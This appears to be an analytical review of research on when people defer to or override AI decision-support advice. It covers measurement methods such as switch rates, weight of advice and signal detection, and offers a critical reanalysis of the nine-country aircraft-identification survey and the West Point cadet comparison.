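# Who Overrides the Machine: Expertise, Rank and Prior AI Exposure in Deference to AI Advice

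## What does it mean to defer to a machine, and how is it measured?

A decision-support system is software that offers a recommendation, which a human may accept or reject. Doctors use such systems to look for cancer in images, lenders use them to judge loan applications, and armed forces use them to identify targets, route supplies and suggest courses of action. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes one of the largest military examples, the US Maven Smart System, which applies computer vision and machine learning to battlefield data but leaves a person to decide what to do with the output. US Central Command reportedly used it in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days.

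Some people accept bad AI recommendations and others reject good ones. Researchers have tried to explain this mainly by people's skill at the task, prior experience with AI, and rank.

To defer to a machine is to adopt its recommendation in place of one's own judgment, and to override it is to decide against the recommendation. Either can be right or wrong. Automation bias is the mistake of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes users who watch both the machine and the task less closely and, in severe cases, side with the machine against contrary evidence.

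Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In 2016, a driver who had been watching a film died in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, after the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, and 736 of the people who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement.

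Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice although relying on it would give better results. Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means following a machine to the degree that its accuracy warrants. Much of the literature instead uses the term "appropriate reliance". *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) complains that this term lacks a good definition and gives the one most researchers use, which is to agree with the machine when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. That standard is demanding because the user does not know at the time whether the machine is right.

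### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Surveys often ask people how much they trust AI. Trust is an attitude, roughly a belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is whether the person acts on the system's recommendation, which an observer can see. Trust and reliance don't always match. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, while someone else distrusts a system but has to use it anyway.

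People's stated willingness to rely on an AI system is only loosely related to how much they actually rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Stated willingness therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. A survey asking officers how far they would trust a targeting aid measures their attitudes, but it is rather weak evidence of how they would act.

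### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on reliance use a design from research on advice-taking, the judge-advisor system. The participant makes a judgment, sees the advice, and then makes a final judgment. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had a sequence of this kind. In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted and rated their confidence again.

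The design depends on the answer participants give before they see the advice. If an analyst and a machine both label an aircraft hostile, the analyst may have deferred or may have reached the same view alone, and only that first answer can show which. But asking for it makes people form a view of their own, which an operator working through a queue of machine-generated targets may never do, so experiments may understate deference in settings where the recommendation comes first. The design also catches commission errors but usually misses omission errors, because participants can revise their answers only after they have received advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiment on West Point cadets.

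Two measures compare a person's first answer with their final one. The switch rate is the share of decisions a person changes after seeing advice, and it suits choices between categories, such as friend or enemy. Some researchers calculate this share over all decisions, and others only over decisions where the first answer conflicted with the advice.

The same behaviour can produce very different rates of deference, depending on whether the rate covers all cases or only those where the person and the AI disagreed. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. In 21% of cases the AI disagreed with the person's first answer and was right, and people then adopted its advice 34% of the time. In another 13% it disagreed and was wrong, and people adopted its advice 20% of the time. By these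 figures, people switched in about 10% of all cases, or about 29% of the cases of disagreement.

For numerical estimates, such as the size of an enemy force, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If an officer estimates 400 troops, the machine's estimate is 600, and the officer settles on 450, the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25, because the officer has moved a quarter of the way to the machine's estimate. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, 1 means the officer fully adopted it, and a negative value means the officer moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. On a two-way choice it can only be 0 or 1, so it shows only whether the person switched. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would mean dividing by zero for anyone who ignored the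 advice.

### Whether the advice was right

Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice. To assess that, researchers sort each trial by whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Missed benefit, which many studies count as algorithm aversion |
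| Advice is wrong | Commission error, which many studies count as automation bias | Correct override |

A single commission error does not prove bias, since a person who follows a very accurate machine will sometimes follow wrong advice. Rejecting good advice does not prove dislike of algorithms either, because, as Kahn and colleagues note, the person may have been confident in their own first answer.

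An example with invented numbers shows why the table matters. Operators A and B each receive 100 friend-or-enemy recommendations from a machine that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and each operator overrides 20 of the recommendations.

| Invented figures | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 76 | 64 |
| Rejects right advice | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 16 | 4 |
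| Follows wrong advice | 4 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions | 92 | 68 |
| Commission errors, of all 100 trials | 4% | 16% |
| Commission errors, of the 20 wrong-advice trials | 20% | 80% |

Two operators who each follow 80% of the recommendations of a machine that is 80% accurate can both look perfectly calibrated, yet differ in how well they use it. Operator A rejects the machine's wrong recommendations. Operator B rejects one in five recommendations, right and wrong alike, as if at random. B gets 68 of 100 decisions right and would have got 80 right by never overriding the machine. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, make the same point with a machine that is right two-thirds of the time. If people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and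 100%.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for judging how well people tell a signal from noise, quantifies the difference. Let H be the share of right advice a person follows, F the share of wrong advice they follow, and z the function that converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures their general reluctance to take advice. Operator A has a d′ of about 2.5, and Operator B has a d′ of zero.

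Berger and colleagues apply the method to real decisions in which the person and the AI disagreed. Their pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, though these figures are rough because the datasets vary considerably. People in these studies were slightly better than chance at spotting bad advice and were generally unwilling to change their minds.

### What to divide by

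The last two rows of the operators' table count the same errors but divide them by different totals. Dividing by all trials is useful to a commander, because it estimates how often this pairing of person and machine will make this kind of mistake. It is a poor way to compare people, because the result depends on the machine's accuracy as well as their conduct. If Operator B had a better machine, wrong in only 5 trials of 100, and still followed four-fifths of the wrong advice, B would make 4 errors. B's all-trials rate would drop to 4%, the same as Operator A's with the poorer machine, but B's rate over wrong-advice trials would still be 80%.

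Published error rates also depend on which trials are included. In the West Point experiment, the estimated rate of commission errors roughly doubles for both cadets and civilians when Kahn and colleagues switch from all trials with AI advice to a statistical model of only the trials where the advice was wrong.

Even dividing only by wrong recommendations can mislead when people differ in skill. In another invented case, a veteran analyst and a novice each receive 20 wrong recommendations on a two-way choice. The veteran's first answer is right in 18 of them and the novice's in 10. Both give up a right first answer half of the time when the machine contradicts it, so they are equally easy to talk out of a right answer. But the veteran switches to the wrong answer 9 times and the novice 5 times, so the veteran looks more gullible per wrong recommendation, at 45% against 25%. Counting wrong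 final answers reverses the order, with 11 for the veteran and 15 for the novice, because the novice was often wrong before seeing the advice.

For this reason, many researchers now look only at trials in which the first answer and the advice conflicted. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the general rule that nobody can infer reliance from a trial where the two agree. Two measures follow from this rule. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice, and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they correct when the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took this approach and 10 used the older one, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Error rates therefore can't be safely compared across the two groups of studies, especially for experts.

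### Skill, AI background and rank

A moderator is a characteristic of a person or setting that changes the size or direction of an effect, here the effect of machine advice on a decision. The first candidate is task expertise, meaning skill and experience in the job itself, not knowledge of AI. The cleanest measure is accuracy on the same task without help, which Berger and colleagues used to sort people into high, middle and low performers. There is less evidence on task expertise than one might expect from the size of the literature, because 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis recruited lay people or online crowd workers.

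AI background is a person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. Kahn and colleagues combine the three in one index with equal weights. They measure knowledge with a short quiz, familiarity with questions about exposure to the subject, and experience by programming, everyday use of AI applications and technical degrees. They took the design from an earlier nine-country experiment, which gave knowledge a fifth of the weight and did not count degrees, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. With a single index, someone who uses a chatbot every day but fails the quiz may get the same score as someone who passes the quiz but has never used a chatbot.

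Rank is a person's place in the hierarchy, and it can affect decisions without changing what anyone believes. Psychologists call the difference in status that makes it harder for a team's juniors to question its seniors an authority gradient. A lieutenant who doubts a recommendation may still act on it because a colonel has endorsed it, and this will appear in the two-by-two table as deference to the machine. Kahn and colleagues raise the related difficulty that standing procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault lies with the organisation that wrote the procedures, and the operator may have no bias.

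Rank, age, expertise and prior AI exposure are hard to separate in a military sample. A colonel is usually older than a lieutenant, has practised the job for longer, and finished early training before current AI tools existed. If colonels in a study overrode a machine more often, they might be spotting errors that lieutenants miss, but they might also be unfamiliar with the system, distrust new software because of their age, or be free to disagree without consequences. The effects can also cancel. If long practice cut commission errors by ten percentage points and weak AI background raised them by ten, a comparison by rank would show no difference, and a reader might conclude that neither mattered.

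Statistical controls help only where the sample contains enough officers who break the pattern, such as colonels who write machine-learning code or lieutenants who spent fifteen years as enlisted analysts, and such officers are rare. Sampling one narrow group removes the overlap but also limits comparison across ranks. Cadets at a single academy are close in age and have not yet been commissioned, so researchers can learn little about rank from them. Kahn and colleagues therefore ask for studies of mid-career and late-career officers, who may differ from cadets in age, life experience, training and education. Researchers cannot randomly assign rank, but they can test skill without the machine, score AI background separately, and randomly assign whether a senior or a junior officer endorses the recommendation.

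## Does a little knowledge of AI make people trust it too much?

One theory holds that people who know a little about AI defer to it more than people who know either nothing or a lot about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people with no AI background would be algorithm-averse, those with some would show automation bias, and those with a great deal would defer moderately and come close to calibrated reliance.

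In 2018 the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning described a "beginner's bubble", in which people with a surface knowledge of a subject become overconfident about it. Horowitz and Kahn applied this research on beginners in other subjects to AI. They expected someone with a slight AI background to know enough to feel they understood an algorithm, but too little to see where it fails. Their test of the theory appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, but the figures below come from the 2023 preprint.

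### Ten aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represent the whole adult population except in China and Russia, where they represent city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a suitable sample because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft in real life, and there is no reason to expect them to do the task differently from anyone else.

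Each respondent learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by a few visible features, then practised on five images with no time limit and found out after each one whether the answer was right. Respondents then judged ten test images, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to decide. In the test images, some features were partly or completely hidden.

After each first answer, a "team member" usually offered a recommendation, and the respondent could keep the answer or switch. The survey software randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and whether its recommendation was right, which made eight kinds of advice. In a ninth, control condition, the respondent received no advice and could not change the first answer.

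The main outcome counts switching whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong, so unless the software drew them unevenly, the adviser was right about half of the time. Respondents had no way to know this, and they did little better themselves, averaging 2.65 of the five practice images right when guessing would have given 2.5. Kahn and colleagues note of the same task that the harder images completely hid one of the identifying features, so nobody could check the advice by eye. A low switch rate in those rounds may reflect caution, stubbornness or indifference, and doesn't show that a person is well calibrated.

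### The AI background index

The nine-country index runs from 0 to 1 and gives two-fifths of its weight to experience, two-fifths to familiarity and one-fifth to knowledge. Everyday applications, such as translation tools and recommendation sites, count towards experience when the respondent recognises them as AI. Familiarity ranges from having heard of AI in the news to having worked in AI research. The knowledge quiz has only two questions.

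A hypothetical supply officer has done some programming, uses several AI applications, follows AI news closely and gets nothing right on the quiz. Her answers might give her 0.6 for experience, 0.5 for familiarity and 0 for knowledge.

| Component | Her score | Original weight | Contribution | Equal weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.6 | 2/5 | 0.24 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity | 0.5 | 2/5 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
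| Knowledge | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Index** | | | **0.44** | | **0.37** |

Equal weights, which Kahn and colleagues later adopted, lower her score by 0.07 because they count the quiz more heavily. With the original weights, a person could score zero on the quiz and still get 0.8 on the index. The theory concerns what people understand about AI, but four-fifths of the index depends on their self-reported exposure to it.

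Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge the smaller weight because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of 9,016 respondents (0.28%) got both questions fully right. Part of the difficulty may have come from a flawed question about what types of artificial intelligence there are. The intended answer seems to be supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, but those are types of machine learning, which is only one branch of AI. A specialist could therefore reasonably have chosen "none of the above".

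### A hump of five percentage points

Respondents switched answers in 23% of the trials with advice. The adviser should have agreed with their first answer in about half of those trials, so if people switched only when it disagreed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

To test the theory, Horowitz and Kahn took the trials with an AI adviser and estimated how the chance of switching changed with the index, holding constant age, sex, education, political ideology, practice score, difficulty and attitude to AI. They included the square of the index so that the line could bend. With B for the index, the estimate is:

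log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 B − 1.547 B²

Horowitz and Kahn report that the predicted chance of switching rises from 20% to a peak of 25%, then falls to 16%. The separate curves for the three components have the same shape. The familiarity curve has the highest peak, rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%. The experience curve goes from 20% to 25% to 18%, and the knowledge curve from 22% to 25% to 16%.

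The equation's curve peaks at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42 on the scale. Starting from the reported 20%, the equation gives the following values.

| AI background index | Position in the sample | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest possible | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median respondent | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three-quarters of respondents score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | Highest score in the summary statistics | 19% |
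| 1.00 | Highest possible, which nobody reached | 16% |

For at least three-quarters of respondents, then, more AI background went with more switching, and switching fell only among the rest. The reported 16% matches the prediction for a score of 1, which no respondent had. At the highest score anyone had, the equation gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. The supply officer's score is just past the peak with the original weights and just short of it with equal weights, although reweighting everyone's scores would also move the peak.

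The raw averages, without the control variables, instead peak near the median score of 0.20 and level off above about 0.31, which is closer to the theory. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference to the controls and the adjustments for country. But the peak's location is uncertain, because it moves from the median to beyond the upper quartile when the method changes.

The statistical support for the bend is moderate. The squared term is significant at the 5% level, with a standard error of 0.653, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.8 to −0.3. That range includes both a pronounced hump and a nearly straight line. A line that rises and then flattens can also produce a significant squared term, so the result doesn't prove that the line comes down again.

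The evidence at the upper end is thin because only 25 people had perfect quiz scores. Each saw ten images, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 110 trials. If they switched 16% of the time, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. That range includes the bottom of the knowledge curve, at 22%. The real margin is wider, because answers from the same person are not independent. With fewer than three such people per country, the data cannot show what AI experts do, and the shape of the curve there comes mostly from the assumption that it is a parabola.

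Kahn and colleagues place West Point cadets, with an average score of 0.41, further along the curve towards calibration than comparable civilians, who average 0.25. But under the 2023 equation, switching peaks at almost exactly 0.41. Even allowing for the different weights in the cadets' index, the curve is a poor basis for predicting that cadets will be well calibrated.

In the preprint's one result about error, Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who did badly in practice and then switched their answers after the AI contradicted them. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than spoiling a right answer, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is the best evidence that a stronger AI background improves judgment as well as changing how often people switch. However, it covers only people with weak practice scores and leaves out those who should have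 switched and didn't.

### Trust, practice scores and difficulty

Other factors had effects of similar size on switching. With an AI adviser, respondents switched 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder images, and 1.7 points more often when the survey described the AI as extensively tested.

Practice scores mattered more. People who got no practice images right switched over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to self-confidence, reasoning that people learned from feedback how good they were. But they never asked how confident people felt, so it is equally possible that people who could do the task needed less help. The best performers also switched more often for a well-tested AI (about 20% of the time) than for one still in testing (16%). A well-tested human analyst, however, persuaded people about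 24% of the time whatever their practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn measured trust by asking people how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister". People with below-average trust paid little attention to how well tested the AI was, while those with above-average trust switched substantially more often when it was well tested. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that greater trust in AI leads to greater reliance on it, but their regressions fit that conclusion less well. In the equation that includes the index, the score for sentiment towards AI has a weakly negative coefficient, which supports the conclusion only if high scores mean distrust.

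It isn't clear that people treated AI and human advisers differently overall. In one of the regressions, the switching rate was 4.5 percentage points higher with an AI adviser. But that regression covers all 90,160 trials, including about 10,000 control trials in which nobody could switch, and it counts those as non-AI trials. Including them this way would produce a gap of about 4.6 points even if people had switched 23% of the time with both AI and human advisers.

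### Is this the Dunning–Kruger effect?

Horowitz and Kahn call their result a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. In a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, people took a test and estimated how well they had done, and those with the lowest scores overestimated themselves most. To find the same effect for AI, researchers would need to know both what people understand about AI and what they think they understand. Horowitz and Kahn tested people's understanding with a two-question quiz but did not directly measure how much people thought they understood.

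The effect is also about confidence in oneself, which can make a person less likely to defer to a machine. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. A lieutenant who overrates his ability to identify aircraft might likewise trust a targeting aid too little. The theory depends on people overrating their knowledge of AI, which might lead them to trust the aid too much, and the experiment didn't measure that kind of overconfidence.

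Statisticians have a more basic objection to the original effect, which is that random error can produce much of the pattern without any special blindness among the unskilled. Suppose people rate themselves at the 65th percentile on average, because most think they are better than average, and that their self-ratings correlate with their test scores at only 0.3. The expected self-rating is then:

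65 + 0.3 × (test percentile − 50)

People at the 10th percentile rate themselves at 53 on average, an overestimate of 43 points. People at the 90th rate themselves at 77, an underestimate of 13. Everyone in this example judges themselves by the same rule with the same amount of error, yet the result looks like the famous graph. This pattern is called regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores on one imperfect measure tend to have less extreme scores on another. Error in the test also affects the result twice, because an unlucky score both puts a person in the bottom group and widens the gap between their score and their self-rating.

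This objection doesn't apply directly to the curve in the nine-country experiment. Horowitz and Kahn plot switching against the index without subtracting one from the other, so an error in a person's index score doesn't automatically change the switching rate. Ordinary random error in the index would make a real hump harder to see. If 70% of the variation in index scores were real and the rest noise, the estimated bend would be about half its true size, because the coefficient on the squared term would be multiplied by 0.7 × 0.7.

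Carelessness is a different kind of error, and it could create a hump. A person who clicks at random will appear to switch answers in half of trials. They will also tend to get a middling score on the AI exposure index, because they will claim some kinds of exposure and not others. If everyone who paid attention switched 20% of the time, one random clicker for every five attentive people in the middle of the scale, and none at the ends, would raise the rate there to 25% and reproduce the whole hump. The low practice scores are consistent with a good deal of guessing, although a difficult task would also explain them.

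Horowitz and Kahn could use their existing data to test whether carelessness causes the hump. Participants who click at random would switch just as often after advice from a human analyst, so the hump should also appear in those trials if carelessness is the cause. If AI background affects trust in AI in particular, the hump should be flatter or absent there. The published models of AI background cover only the trials with an AI adviser.

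### Rising lines, falling lines and reversals

In studies of attitudes, the relationship between knowledge of AI and support for it takes other shapes, depending on the job people imagine AI doing. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used representative US surveys of 1,000 adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons on a four-point scale. People with more familiarity and expertise in AI and similar technologies were more supportive of all of these except weapons. The researchers had not expected familiarity to increase support for weapons. Most people know autonomous weapons from films and campaigns, not from using them.

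Horowitz and colleagues found that familiarity with the task had the opposite effect. People were less willing to accept automation of things they were used to doing themselves, while those who already let others drive them, through ride-sharing apps, were more positive about self-driving cars. An officer can therefore know AI well and still resist a system that takes over part of his job, and a single scale of AI background will not measure that resistance.

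*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Of the 301 online participants Tully and colleagues polled, 64% predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers. Unlike Horowitz and Kahn, Tully and colleagues mostly measured AI literacy with long multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions, so their scores don't depend on how people rate themselves.

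In a sample of 1,006 people representative of the US population, each additional correct answer on a 25-question test of AI knowledge was associated with a 0.10-point drop in preference for AI over a human, measured on a seven-point scale. In another study, 234 undergraduates said how they would use a chatbot for written assignments, on a scale from not using it to submitting its work unchanged. Students who scored lower on AI knowledge leaned further towards letting it do the work. About 42% of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but the result's statistical significance was the same with or without them.

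Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who don't know how AI works are more likely to feel awe when it tells a joke or gives advice on a date, and this makes them want to use it. People with lower literacy wanted to use AI more even though they rated it as less capable and were more afraid of it. This is almost the reverse of the overconfidence that Horowitz and Kahn describe.

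The relationship reversed for tasks that need no distinctly human qualities. In the last study by Tully and colleagues, which compared the two kinds of task directly, people with higher AI literacy were more in favour of using AI for these tasks. Sorting aircraft by wing shape looks much more like one of them than like telling jokes. The work therefore implies that people who know more about AI should be more willing to take its advice on aircraft, which fits the rising part of the nine-country curve, not the falling part.

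| Study | AI background | Outcome | What it measures | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mostly self-reported exposure | Switching after advice | Use, with one result on error | Rises, then falls slightly |
| Horowitz and colleagues | Familiarity and expertise | Support for four technologies | Attitude | Rises, except for weapons |
| Tully and colleagues | Mostly tested knowledge | Preferences, intended use and reported past use | Attitude and self-reported use | Falls, but rises for tasks that need no human qualities |

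Tully and colleagues fitted straight lines, so they could not have detected a relationship that rises and then falls. Their study of 401 online workers is the only one of the seven in which people reported their past use of AI. Participants said how often they had used various tools over the past six months. Frequent use doesn't necessarily mean misplaced trust, since someone may use a chatbot every day and check everything it produces.

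*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) applies that distinction to language models. It starts from the idea that AI literacy changes how students use a model, not how much. More literate students would be expected to question and verify its output, and less literate ones to depend on it. If that is right, a scale that records only how often people take AI advice could show no effect of literacy even if the quality of their reliance changed considerably.

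Self-rated literacy is a weak test of that idea. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people rated their own AI literacy on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.17. The lowest band in the analysis includes everyone below 5, even people who rated themselves above the middle of the scale. Few participants saw themselves as beginners, so the study provides little evidence about the stage at which the theory predicts that deference will rise.

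A better test would give people advice known to be wrong and compare those who understand AI with those who don't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) does the first of these. Its participants answered questions chosen so that the AI was almost always wrong, and its advice made them less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether people would resist such advice better if they had learned how and when language models fail.

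## Do cadets follow wrong machine advice less often than civilians?

In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed a machine's wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians did. The cadets were also much better at the task, and they came from one country while the civilians came from nine, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap was due to the cadets' military education.

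Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect cadets to follow wrong advice either more or less often than civilians. Officers might defer too much because speed matters in combat, because they know how fallible they are under pressure, or because few of them have studied AI in technical depth. But West Point teaches every cadet the basics of AI and its military uses, and cadets expect to work with such systems in combat, so they have a strong motive to learn when to doubt them. In either case, Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would reject good advice less often than civilians.

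### Two groups of 22-year-olds

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets a survey, and 236 (44.6%) completed it for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course marks. The cadets did the same aircraft task as respondents in the nine-country experiment by Horowitz and Kahn. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in that experiment's 2022 data who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

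Both groups were about 22 years old on average, but they differed in most other ways.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Countries | United States | Nine |
| Male | 72% | 43% |
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| AI knowledge score (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
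| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The difference in practice scores is probably the most important. The average civilian did little better than guessing, while most of the cadets could do the task.

### Error rates of 4% and 9%, or 8% and 18%

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. They counted each such switch as automation bias, specifically a commission error, and used only the five easier images, where enough of the aircraft was visible for a careful person to check the advice by eye. In a regression that held AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex constant, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

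Both pairs of figures describe the same mistakes. The lower pair is their share of all trials with AI advice, and the higher pair is their share of only the trials with wrong advice, which should have been about half of the total.

| Easier images with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
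| Trials with wrong advice (half of all trials) | about 258 | about 796 |
| Share of wrong-advice trials | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Regression estimate for wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The best estimate of how often a cadet will give in when the machine is wrong is about 8%, but it rests on only 20 errors. In the regression, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than a civilian's, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% lower. Cadets therefore very probably made fewer of these errors, though the difference could be modest or very large.

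The comparison may understate how well cadets resisted bad advice. With only two possible answers, a person can switch to the wrong one only if their first answer was right, and cadets were probably right more often. If first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, cadets started with the right answer in about 199 of their wrong-advice trials and switched in 20 (10%), while civilians started with the right answer in about 414 and switched in 143 (35%). If civilians' first answers were more accurate in the test than in practice, their rate would be lower, but it could not fall below 18%.

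### Did both groups reject almost all the good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever makes cadets less prone to automation bias does not make them more willing to follow correct advice.

These percentages cannot mean what they appear to mean. The advice was right in about half of the trials, so even someone who rejected all of it would have rejected right advice in only about 50% of trials. By these figures, cadets rejected right advice 229 times in about 258 chances, and civilians 718 times in about 796. That is about 90% in each group, which would mean that people rarely took good advice.

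The most likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues included trials where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. They write that they kept only trials where the AI contradicted that answer, but the trial counts don't fit that. Each of the 702 civilians saw five easier images, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis has 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is 524 and the actual number is 516. Keeping only contradictions would have left roughly half as many trials.

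Kahn and colleagues define following the advice as switching to it. Under that definition, a cadet who correctly labels an aircraft hostile and keeps that answer after the machine agrees would count as rejecting correct advice. If the cadet's first answer is wrong and the machine makes the same mistake, keeping the wrong answer would count as correctly rejecting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues do not say in the online appendix how they treated these trials.

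Assuming that first answers were again as accurate as in practice gives a rough estimate of true rejections. The machine would have agreed with the cadets in about 199 of their 258 right-advice trials and contradicted a wrong first answer in the other 59 or so. The cadets would have stuck to their answer in 30 of these, or about half. For civilians, the same calculation gives 304 rejections in 382 trials, or about 80%. The cadets' figure is very sensitive to the exact number of right-advice trials. It would be 68% if there were 247 and 35% if there were 269. Still, the two groups may have differed a great deal in their willingness to accept a correction, even though their published rates are the same.

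The published figures are therefore poor evidence that cadets were as averse to algorithms as civilians, or that both groups were far more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, as Kahn and colleagues also claim. The count of commission errors doesn't have this problem, because a person who already agrees with the machine cannot switch to its answer.

### Cadets paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested

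Cadets switched answers less often than civilians regardless of the advice, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. Kahn and colleagues report higher rates in their summary tables, 14% and 23%, and do not explain the discrepancy. In both versions, the cadets' rate is a little over half the civilians'.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. Civilians switched at almost the same rate regardless of the description, 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made little difference to cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibration, since West Point tries to teach cadets to trust a system only as far as its performance justifies.

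Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible in a real unit, but it could not improve accuracy in the experiment. The software assigned the descriptions at random, and the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The result therefore shows that cadets respond to information about testing, but not that they can tell when a particular recommendation is wrong.

Cadets also gave more sceptical answers to the attitude questions. Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage who disagreed with a statement from the percentage who agreed. For the statement that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, the result was −6.9 percentage points among cadets and +26.6 among civilians. Cadets were also more worried about the dangers of AI, although more of them found it exciting and saw benefits in it.

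The experiment may have partly shaped these answers. Respondents gave them after judging ten aircraft with an adviser that was wrong about half the time. Cadets who could identify aircraft could notice the mistakes more easily than civilians who were guessing, so some of the cadets' doubt about the accuracy of AI may have come from seeing this AI make mistakes.

### Did education and exposure to AI make the difference?

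Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making, with and without AI, helped them use the advice appropriately, but say that they cannot prove this and that the cause is outside the scope of their paper. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further by presenting the effect of training as a finding. But the experiment compared people who were already at West Point with people who were not. It did not train anyone or measure the cadets before they arrived.

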